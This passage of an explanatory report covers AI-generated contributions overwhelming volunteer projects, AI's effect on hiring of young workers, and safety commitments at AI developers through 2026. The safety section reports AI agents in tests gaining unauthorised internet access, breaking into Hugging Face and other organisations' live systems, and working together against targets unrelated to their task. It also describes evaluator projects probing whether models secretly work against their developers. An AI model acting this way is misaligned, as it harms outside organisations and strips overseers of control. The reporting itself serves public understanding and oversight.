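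Jazzband, a volunteer group that maintained software, let every member change its shared code. Willison (2026) quotes its founder, Jannis Leidel, who decided to close it because a flood of AI-generated contributions had made that openness unsafe. Leidel wrote that only one in ten AI-generated code changes met projects' standards. If each change takes an hour to check and a good one saves five hours of work, volunteers spend ten hours checking ten changes to save five hours of work. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's free software, responded by letting projects switch off outside contributions. This protects volunteers' time but also shuts out good contributors.

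Scientific journals could face the same problem. Reimers and Waldfogel cite research showing that academics who adopt language models write substantially more papers, all of which need reviewers.

### The end of decomp.dev

Better AI would help the reviewers if more of its contributions were worth accepting. But good AI work can also drive volunteers away. Some hobbyists reconstruct the source code of old video games by writing code until it produces exactly the same machine code as the original. Many games took years. In 2024 Luke Street created decomp.dev, a website that showed how much of each game the volunteers had reconstructed.

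According to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, AI models became useful for decompiling games early in 2026, though their code still needed a lot of cleaning up and cost too much for what it achieved. Newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are cheaper, work for longer and write more natural code. In October 2026 Street announced that he was closing the decompilation site, though Gameliner's *Decompilatie website stopt* says it will stay online for existing projects and accept no new ones.

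Street agreed that AI could speed up the work considerably when people guided it and reviewed the results. He complained that some people copied unfinished projects and "finished" them with AI against the wishes of those who had started them, and that others rushed out barely working PC versions of games while volunteers were still reconstructing the code. GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken* quotes him saying that the percentages had become "a hollow numbers game".

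Unlike curl's maintainers, the hobbyists could test code automatically, because a computer can check whether two programs match. But code can pass that test and still be hard to read, which defeats the purpose for people who want to learn how a game works. The volunteers had worked for credit, company and the satisfaction of solving a hard problem, and AI made all of these harder to get. Players may still gain, since more old games will run on new machines. Economic statistics would not include most of the volunteers' loss because their work was unpaid.

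The same tools have made some game developers more secretive. VGC's *ReVamp developer cancels public playtest* (2026) reports that the Spanish studio Digital Sun replaced a public test of its next game with a smaller one because it feared that someone would use AI to clone the game and sell the copy first. No one had done so, but the fear alone hurts small studios, which find many of their customers through early public tests.

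### What platforms have tried

Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which seems to limit how many people hear them. Their share of streams was between 1% and 3% in April 2026 and still in that range in October, although daily uploads had grown from 75,000 to 90,000. A proper test would compare Deezer with a similar service that recommends AI music. The policy also penalises musicians who use AI honestly, and it has not stopped the uploads. Someone who sends the same songs to many services loses little when one service hides them. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud or unplayed for six months.

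In Deezer's surveys, 80% of people wanted labels on AI music. On the stock-image platform, AI and human artists both continued to sell under a labelling rule, but the rule covered every market that admitted AI, so the study can't separate the effect of labelling from the effect of admitting AI. Labels depend on honest disclosure or a good detector. Apple Music relies on record labels and distributors to declare AI tracks, and a fraudster has no reason to declare them. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company but doesn't tell readers.

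Amazon also limits uploads, to ten books a week. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a man who tries to add that many each week and has 445 books on sale, all written by ChatGPT. Some have never sold a copy. The limit still allows 520 books a year, so it stops only the most extreme uploaders, and releases nearly tripled despite it. Kim and colleagues suggest that art sites also limit uploads and put AI work on separate pages, but they did not test either measure.

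A fee would make uploaders pay for the crowding they cause, much as a tax on automation would charge a firm for its rivals' lost sales. In the gardening example, a fee of 90 per guide would raise the cost of an AI guide from 10 to 100 and cut the number of guides from 100,000 to 10,000. It would add only 9% to the cost of a guide that costs 1,000 to write, though a poor first-time author might struggle to pay it. Curl instead removed its reward for reporting flaws, which gives people less reason to send worthless reports but also less reason to spend weeks looking for a real flaw.

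Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to fans, has banned AI-generated music entirely. Street considered a ban on AI projects at decomp.dev but decided that one hobbyist should not have to judge which ones were good enough. A music site that bans AI-generated music also has to recognise it. Most listeners can't tell it from human-made music, so the site has to rely on detectors, which uploaders have good reason to try to fool.

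## Jobs, hiring and layoffs since ChatGPT

Four years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the United States as a whole has seen neither the rising unemployment nor the falling pay that a flood of cheap AI labour would cause in the occupations AI can do. But young people are finding fewer openings in those occupations, and economists disagree about how much of the decline AI has caused.

### The national figures

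American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, the lowest rate since January 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* also reports that hourly pay rose by 3.0% over the year, the smallest increase in almost six years.

Other changes in the labour market make AI's effect hard to find in these totals. About 178,000 people left the labour force in November, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Retirements and the Trump administration's restrictions on immigration have left fewer people competing for jobs, so some economists think unemployment could stay level even if employers added almost no jobs. The biggest job losses were in hotels, restaurants and bars, where language models can do little of the work.

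Building and equipping data centres for AI also creates jobs. The investment boom helped factories add 13,000 jobs in November and construction firms add 8,000. These jobs may not last once the building slows, and few suit office workers whose tasks AI has taken over. Economists who want to isolate AI's effect therefore compare occupations whose work AI can do with those whose work it can't.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

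The best-known comparison uses data from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million of these workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It scored each occupation's exposure to AI based on how many of its tasks a language model could speed up, sorted the occupations into fifths by score, and tracked employment in each fifth by workers' age.

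They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% across the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

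The shortfall came mainly from less hiring. Young people who already had jobs in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose them after 2022, as did most other workers. Base pay followed much the same trend in more and less exposed occupations, though ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in highly paid office work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over to Claude. It was flat or rising where people mainly used Claude for help, although this second finding is less clear in newer data. The decline was steepest in the states that use Claude most. One possible reason young workers are affected more is that models are good at knowledge people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate can offer, and worse at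 what people learn on the job.

Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the loss would be only about 1% of all jobs, so it could be serious for one group and still leave the national unemployment rate almost unchanged.

### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the shortfall but say they have not shown that AI caused it. They tested several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed.

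| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, and employers may have wanted fewer new graduates for other reasons, because the pandemic damaged their schooling, for example. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect.

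Exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT. They boomed during the pandemic, when office workers could work from home, but among young workers they have since fallen about 30 percentage points relative to other occupations from their 2020 peak. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, which was over by late 2022. The other 17-point decline came afterwards and continued long after interest rates had peaked, so a return to normal can't explain it.

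The results also depend on method and data. Earlier versions of the study emphasised comparisons of workers within the same firm, which gave a 13% decline in 2025. Those estimates proved sensitive when the economists improved their matching of job titles to occupations, and they now lead with the simpler 19% figure. ADP's clients are also not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in ADP's data but 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration.

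Other researchers emphasise the general shortage of openings. When firms stop both hiring and firing, new graduates struggle to find work while existing employees keep their jobs, whatever AI can do. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes the argument that such a slowdown explains some of the apparent losses among beginners. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study of workers aged 20 to 29 in which the link with AI exposure was no longer statistically significant after allowing for remote work and a recession.

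Job advertisements are mixed too. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) collects figures showing that American entry-level postings fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7%. Yet employers surveyed that spring planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026 than from the year before. AI probably accounts for some of the 19% gap, since the gap is widest where people use AI to automate, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether AI's share is small or large.

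### Unemployment surveys and Danish records

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) looked for the same effect in the government's monthly household survey. They measured exposure by what people were already using Claude for at work, and gave fully automated tasks twice the weight of tasks where Claude only helped. Computer programmers were the most exposed, with 75% of their work covered, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no measurable exposure.

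Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment has not risen measurably faster in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI than in the unexposed ones. The survey could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so it rules out a white-collar slump like the recession of 2007 to 2009 but could miss a smaller change. Hiring is the better place to look, because a graduate who has never had a job may not appear in the unemployment figures for any occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory found that people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, but that result is barely statistically significant, and they found no such fall among older workers.

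Danish data show which workers and employers use AI, which neither American study could observe. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to monthly records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, such as accounting, teaching and software development. People who used chatbots earned no more or less than similar people who didn't, and the study rules out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even of daily users.

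Young Danes had also lost ground in exposed occupations, but the losses were no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. That is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, in which a firm buys AI and then stops hiring beginners. But *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* describes an American study, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, in which firms that adopted AI did cut junior hiring relative to senior employment. The American study identified adopters partly from job advertisements that asked for AI skills, which may pick out firms that were serious about automating, whereas a Danish employer could count as an adopter just by encouraging staff to use ChatGPT.

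The Danish result is also limited because the records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do long jobs unaided. Comparing adopters with other firms can miss harm that spreads between them, such as the lost sales in the AI Layoff Trap. A firm that stops hiring because it expects to use AI next year would also count as a firm without AI.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

In February 2026 Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Its head, Jack Dorsey, said the business was strong and that AI tools let much smaller teams do more. The share price jumped. But Block had more than tripled its staff between 2019 and 2023, so some of the cut may have corrected earlier overhiring. Dorsey's explanation doesn't establish that AI replaced the workers, which would require evidence that AI now does their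 work.

Many firms cut staff before they have evidence of what AI can do for them. The management researchers Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives in December 2025. Of these, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Executives who expect to need fewer people have a reason to cut early if investors reward it. Blaming AI also sounds better than admitting to weak sales or past mistakes, though some firms may avoid mentioning AI because it would anger their staff.

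Commonwealth Bank of Australia acted on a prediction that turned out to be wrong. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and answering phones themselves. The bank apologised in August and reversed the cuts. Its staff had a union strong enough to challenge its figures, which workers at many firms lack.

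In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats, which it said was the work of 700 people, and it stopped hiring. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, and its total staff continued to shrink as people left. Although the case is often told as a failure of AI, Klarna successfully automated a large share of the work before going somewhat too far.

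### Hiring less at 58 companies

Interviews can get closer to firms' actual decisions than press releases can. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the company's economists held 66 interviews at 58 American companies, including law firms, dental practices and a trucking company. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* gives the main counts:

| Effect on staff | Companies |
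|---|---|
| AI eliminated a role and somebody lost a job | 2 |
| Pushed out people who refused to use AI | 5 |
| Cut contractors | 9 |
| Hired more people because of AI | 10 |
| Hired fewer people than they would have without AI | About two-thirds |

All of the companies were Anthropic's customers, and most of the evidence is what their staff said. Firms that tried Claude and gave it up are missing from the sample, so it can't show how common any of this is across the economy. But the staff's accounts fit the payroll data, in which employers hire fewer people and rarely dismiss those they have.

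A firm can shrink quickly without layoffs. If 15% of its staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it will be more than a third smaller after three years. Lists of layoffs omit these unfilled jobs, so they will understate AI's effect even as some firms exaggerate it. Shrinking this way protects existing staff at the expense of newcomers, unlike automatic dialling, which harmed telephone operators who already had jobs.

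Contractors have less protection. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that one financial company in the study dropped well over a hundred data processors and developers abroad. A firm can outsource a task only if it can describe the task precisely, and a precise description also makes the task easy to give to an AI. American employment figures will not include these losses, which may appear first in countries with large outsourcing industries.

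The firms that gained most from AI had usually reorganised work. Some gave one person responsibility for a whole process, for example by having programmers help design the product and talk to customers. Firms that only bought AI subscriptions gained much less. According to Inc. Russia, 55% of nearly 300 uses of AI raised the amount or quality of work, while 19% had no clear benefit yet. The problem people mentioned most often was the amount of AI output that somebody had to check.

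One company hoped AI would let it avoid 90% of its planned hiring of application processors. But its staff kept spending more than ten minutes checking each application, when managers thought two were enough. The staff may have been slow because they feared for their jobs, or because they knew better than their managers what could go wrong.

### From faster tasks to more output

Controlled experiments offer good evidence that AI speeds up some tasks. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found in 2023 that ChatGPT cut the time professionals took on short writing tasks by 40% and improved the results. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a study in which an AI assistant raised workers' average productivity, with much larger gains for novices than for experienced staff.

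The gains look much smaller across a whole job. In an earlier version of their Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots saved users 3% of their time on average. The two results are compatible, because if writing takes up a tenth of someone's week and AI saves 40% of that time, it saves 4% of the week. In the later version, 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, but employers don't benefit from all of it. Qubit mentions a manager who complained that staff used the ten hours a week they gained to walk their dogs.

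People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR test in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust surveys in which workers estimate their own gains.

Anthropic's own records are a better guide to what current agents can do at a firm built around them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August its employees' agents were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives these changes in output per person between December 2025 and May 2026:

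| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code changes per engineer | 5.1 times |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1 times |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7 times |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 times |

These are large gains for six months, but they exaggerate what AI added to the company's output. A fivefold rise in code changes doesn't mean five times as much useful software, and booming demand for Anthropic's products must also have helped its salespeople. The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not, and output rose sharply among the adopters. That makes it more likely that the agents caused the increase, though the keenest engineers may have adopted them first.

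The staff could not keep up with what the agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even employees outside technical roles would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. This is the kind of bottleneck described in the growth models. If writing code takes a third of the time needed to finish a product, making coding five times as fast shortens the total time by only about a quarter.

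Other companies seem to have the same trouble. In One Useful Thing's *The Organizational AI Gap*, executives describe teams of two or three people becoming ten to a hundred times more productive, with no comparable boom across their companies. Such teams soon have to wait for lawyers, salespeople and managers who work at the old pace. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a large survey of firms by Yotzov and colleagues (2026), which found that AI was widespread but most firms saw little effect on employment or productivity.

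For the abundance case, this evidence is encouraging about what AI can do but disappointing about how much of the benefit reaches customers. The broad studies mostly cover chatbots, or firms that have only begun to reorganise, so they may understate what agents will add. Electric motors also brought little benefit until owners redesigned their factories, which took decades. Larger gains from AI could follow a similar course, but they may be just as slow to arrive.

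### The same with fewer people, or more with the same number

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei distinguishes two ways for a firm to use AI. It can do the same work with fewer people, which saves money, or do more with the same number. He thinks AI companies can steer some customers towards the second, although the market will produce both.

If AI lets each of a firm's 100 programmers do 50% more work, the firm can produce as much as before with 67 programmers, or keep all 100 and produce 50% more. Keeping all 100 makes sense only if customers want the extra software. If the price falls by a third, they have to buy 50% more for the firm's revenue to stay the same. A firm with a long list of things to build will therefore keep its programmers, while one that processes a fixed number of insurance claims has little use for the extra capacity.

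Much of the measured benefit so far comes from AI doing work that would otherwise have gone undone. A dental practice in Anthropic's interviews used an AI agent to answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail, which helped patients and displaced nobody. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's own staff said that nobody would have done 27% of their AI-assisted work without AI. Both examples support the abundance case's claim that useful work goes undone because skilled time is scarce.

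For someone looking for a job, though, the two choices can have the same result. A firm that grows by half with the same number of employees has no jobs for the people it would once have hired. Six AI-based start-ups in the interviews estimated that without AI they would need four times as many employees, on average. Some of those extra jobs would have existed without AI, but some of the companies would probably never have started if they had needed so many people.

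Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The company tripled in size in a year, and if its technical hiring had also tripled, it would have hired as many juniors as before. But most employers can't grow that fast, so with a similar drop in the junior share, they would hire far fewer juniors.

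Bartesian, a Chicago company that makes cocktail machines, uses AI for routine work that used to occupy its senior staff. Senior staff have fallen from half of its workforce to a tenth in five years, and its founder says he now has more room to hire juniors. This fits the experiments in which AI helps novices most.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* is about how firms will develop experienced workers if AI does the tasks beginners used to learn from. A firm that trains a beginner pays for her mistakes, but a rival can hire her once she is skilled. Her routine work used to cover some of that cost, but AI now does that work for less. Each firm may then leave the training to others, although all of them will need people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

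## Safety under commercial pressure at AI developers and their customers, 2023 to 2026

Firms that give work to AI rely heavily on safety tests run by the model's developer, which is usually hurrying to release its next model before its rivals. Since 2023, AI developers have made many promises about safety, and competition has made most of them harder to keep.

### From the pause letter to weaker promises

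In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that year. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone much, so safety researchers would have had little to study.

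Developers promised to test their models and hold back dangerous ones. Anthropic published the first such plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other companies followed. No American law required these plans, so a company could rewrite its own at any time.

Safety testing soon got shorter. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new OpenAI models, while one had been given six months to test GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. That is plausible, but a GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

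The same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to make sure the overall risk did not rise much.

Anthropic also changed its promises. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions before it built a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, although it had not published the detailed warning signs for the fourth level. Anthropic called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a 2024 revision. The lapse was fairly small, because the model did get the protections meant for it.

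In the third version of the policy, in early 2026, Anthropic went much further and dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The policy now lists what Anthropic will do alone and, separately, what it thinks every developer should have to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change it whenever it likes. Anthropic may well be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but it had made the earlier promise for cases where other developers did not stop.

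### Holding back Mythos

Weeks later, in April 2026, Anthropic did hold back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at exploiting security flaws. The company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, it was the first model since GPT-2, in 2019, that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

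The delay must have cost Anthropic sales, so developers do not always give in to competitive pressure. But the circumstances favoured caution. The danger was immediate and easy to explain, and customers would have known whom to blame. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though it was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. A developer with that lead can wait two months without falling behind.

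OpenAI slowed down only after an accident. In July 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in a test of their hacking ability had gained unauthorised internet access and then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* explains that the agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the test was meant to find the limits of what they could do. The same month, Anthropic said it had found three cases of Claude models entering other organisations' live systems without permission during evaluations.

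In August OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. It also delayed parts of the development and release of its next model, Astra, which it later judged capable of attacking well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

### The resignations

Many employees thought such pauses would not be enough. In July 2026, 1,171 people working at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

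Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before, said AI companies were investing too little in safety. Coxon's resignation received wide attention, and members of Congress began to call for new laws before the November elections.

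David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left soon afterwards. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules will not help unless their culture changes. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it did slow down when necessary. At about the same time, it fired three safety researchers, reportedly for sharing information improperly while working with an outside group.

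People who resign in protest are not representative of a company's staff. Robinson's account still carries some weight, because he had seen the evidence behind OpenAI's published reports and was mainly concerned about ordinary carelessness rather than human extinction.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay in which he changed his mind about slowing down. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together against targets unrelated to their task. They did little damage, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

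He did not propose to stop training models. He wanted developers to improve them more slowly, so that safety work could keep up, and thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
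2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would not require it to slow down. The second step needs governments, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

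Three competitors backed him the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour of the essay's appearance, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed an hour and a half after that. Altman also promised to bring in evaluators with employee-like access. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said that evening that the direction was right but the details needed work. In July he had proposed an industry body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

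They did not all mean the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new abilities out of their products. Withholding them would protect customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI's own tests.

### Sacks's challenge and the lead over China

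David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, answered that firms were already free to slow down. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show they wanted rules that would hurt their rivals, or that the call was an election stunt.

As the race models show, a developer can sincerely want everybody to slow down and still refuse to go first, so carrying on at full speed would not prove Amodei insincere. But Sacks's challenge is fair for measures that would barely reduce a company's lead, such as letting inspectors in, publishing accident reports or testing a model for another month.

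The companies also had money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up development. But Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until after 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Amodei admitted that China limits how far the plan can go. If American companies lead by eight months, they can slow down by a total of eight months before Chinese developers overtake them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his hope of lengthening the lead through tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft. These measures make the third step harder, since he was asking China to cooperate while trying to hold it back.

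Neither government welcomed the essay. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance. The two governments did later set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

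On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on audits and oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord has no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Companies can therefore choose their own auditors, much as steamboat owners could look for a lenient inspector under the law of 1838.

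### What the developers did next

The releases of October and November show no obvious slowdown. Google released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

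Release dates are an imperfect test of whether the call for restraint had an effect, because outsiders cannot tell what the companies would have released without it. The companies also kept some precautions. Anthropic sold a less restricted version of its new model only to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, and Google at first limited one of its models to selected users.

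METR's November study of Anthropic came closer to measuring the pace itself, because METR could interview staff and see results from unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and that the pace could rise further.

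This shows how much slowing down would be needed just to return to the pace of 2025. It does not show that Anthropic broke its word, since METR began work before the essay appeared and much of its evidence was older. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions made the work harder to check. The company withheld what was driving the acceleration because the details were commercially valuable and could have helped rivals speed up too.

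In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for laws that would make developers assess risks, submit to audits and admit embedded evaluators. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that a company can counteract a race to the bottom by starting a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a good practice, some job candidates choose the company for that reason, and other companies copy the practice to avoid losing them. He conceded that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

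Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is a good example of that race. Critics reply that Anthropic has mostly sped up the other race. Their complaints in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automated research and the weaker Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei replies by citing, among other things, the delay of Mythos, strict filters against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Both lists are largely accurate. Anthropic has made real sacrifices for safety, but it has not chosen to fall behind its competitors.

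### Whether the evaluators got in

By the end of November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had made agreements with outside evaluators, on very different terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* give the details.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
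| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with office space and company computers | Material chosen for each project, no access to Slack, and limits on which staff they can talk to |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Terms vary. Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
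| Checks whether the company follows its own safety practices | Yes | No |

Anthropic has kept most of its promise to METR. It still withholds customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models. Its other evaluators have much narrower access, and SecureBio, which reviews risks from biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

OpenAI's agreements give evaluators much less access than Altman promised. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and Transluce's first project lasts six weeks, although Altman had endorsed a proposal for continuing access. METR will examine one large training run, which is less than it had asked for. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, asked why evaluators had to negotiate over small improvements when Altman had already promised them the same access as an employee. OpenAI says it has to balance deep access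 against security and confidentiality, and it plans longer projects later.

The projects are still worth having. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It also reports that California sued OpenAI that week. The state's attorney general alleges that the break-in at Hugging Face was one of 80 loss-of-control incidents and that OpenAI put growth before safety. No court has yet ruled on those claims.

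Trade secrets are the main difficulty, and a company's good intentions cannot remove it, because the facts an evaluator needs to judge a risk are often the ones a competitor would most like to see. Amodei himself wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and thezvi strongly supports this remark in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

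### Pressure inside the firms that buy AI

Most businesses will never train a model, but their managers can feel similar pressure to hurry. The British Standards Institution surveyed 1,287 business leaders and found that 41% felt pressure from senior leadership to adopt AI, and 51% often used AI without asking whether it was the best option.

The institution earns money from standards and certification, so it gains when companies worry about using AI badly. The second figure may also include trivial uses, such as tidying up an email. Some directors may push for AI because they want to look modern, rather than because of competitors. Still, the survey is consistent with other executives' admissions that many firms cut staff because of what they expected AI to do.

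A manager who adopts AI quickly can report it at the next meeting, while the harm from a mistake may appear a year later in another department. This is an externality within a single company, and senior leaders could correct it by rewarding managers for results instead of for the number of AI tools they use.

Hasty use has led to some well-documented failures:

- Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about refunds. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay.
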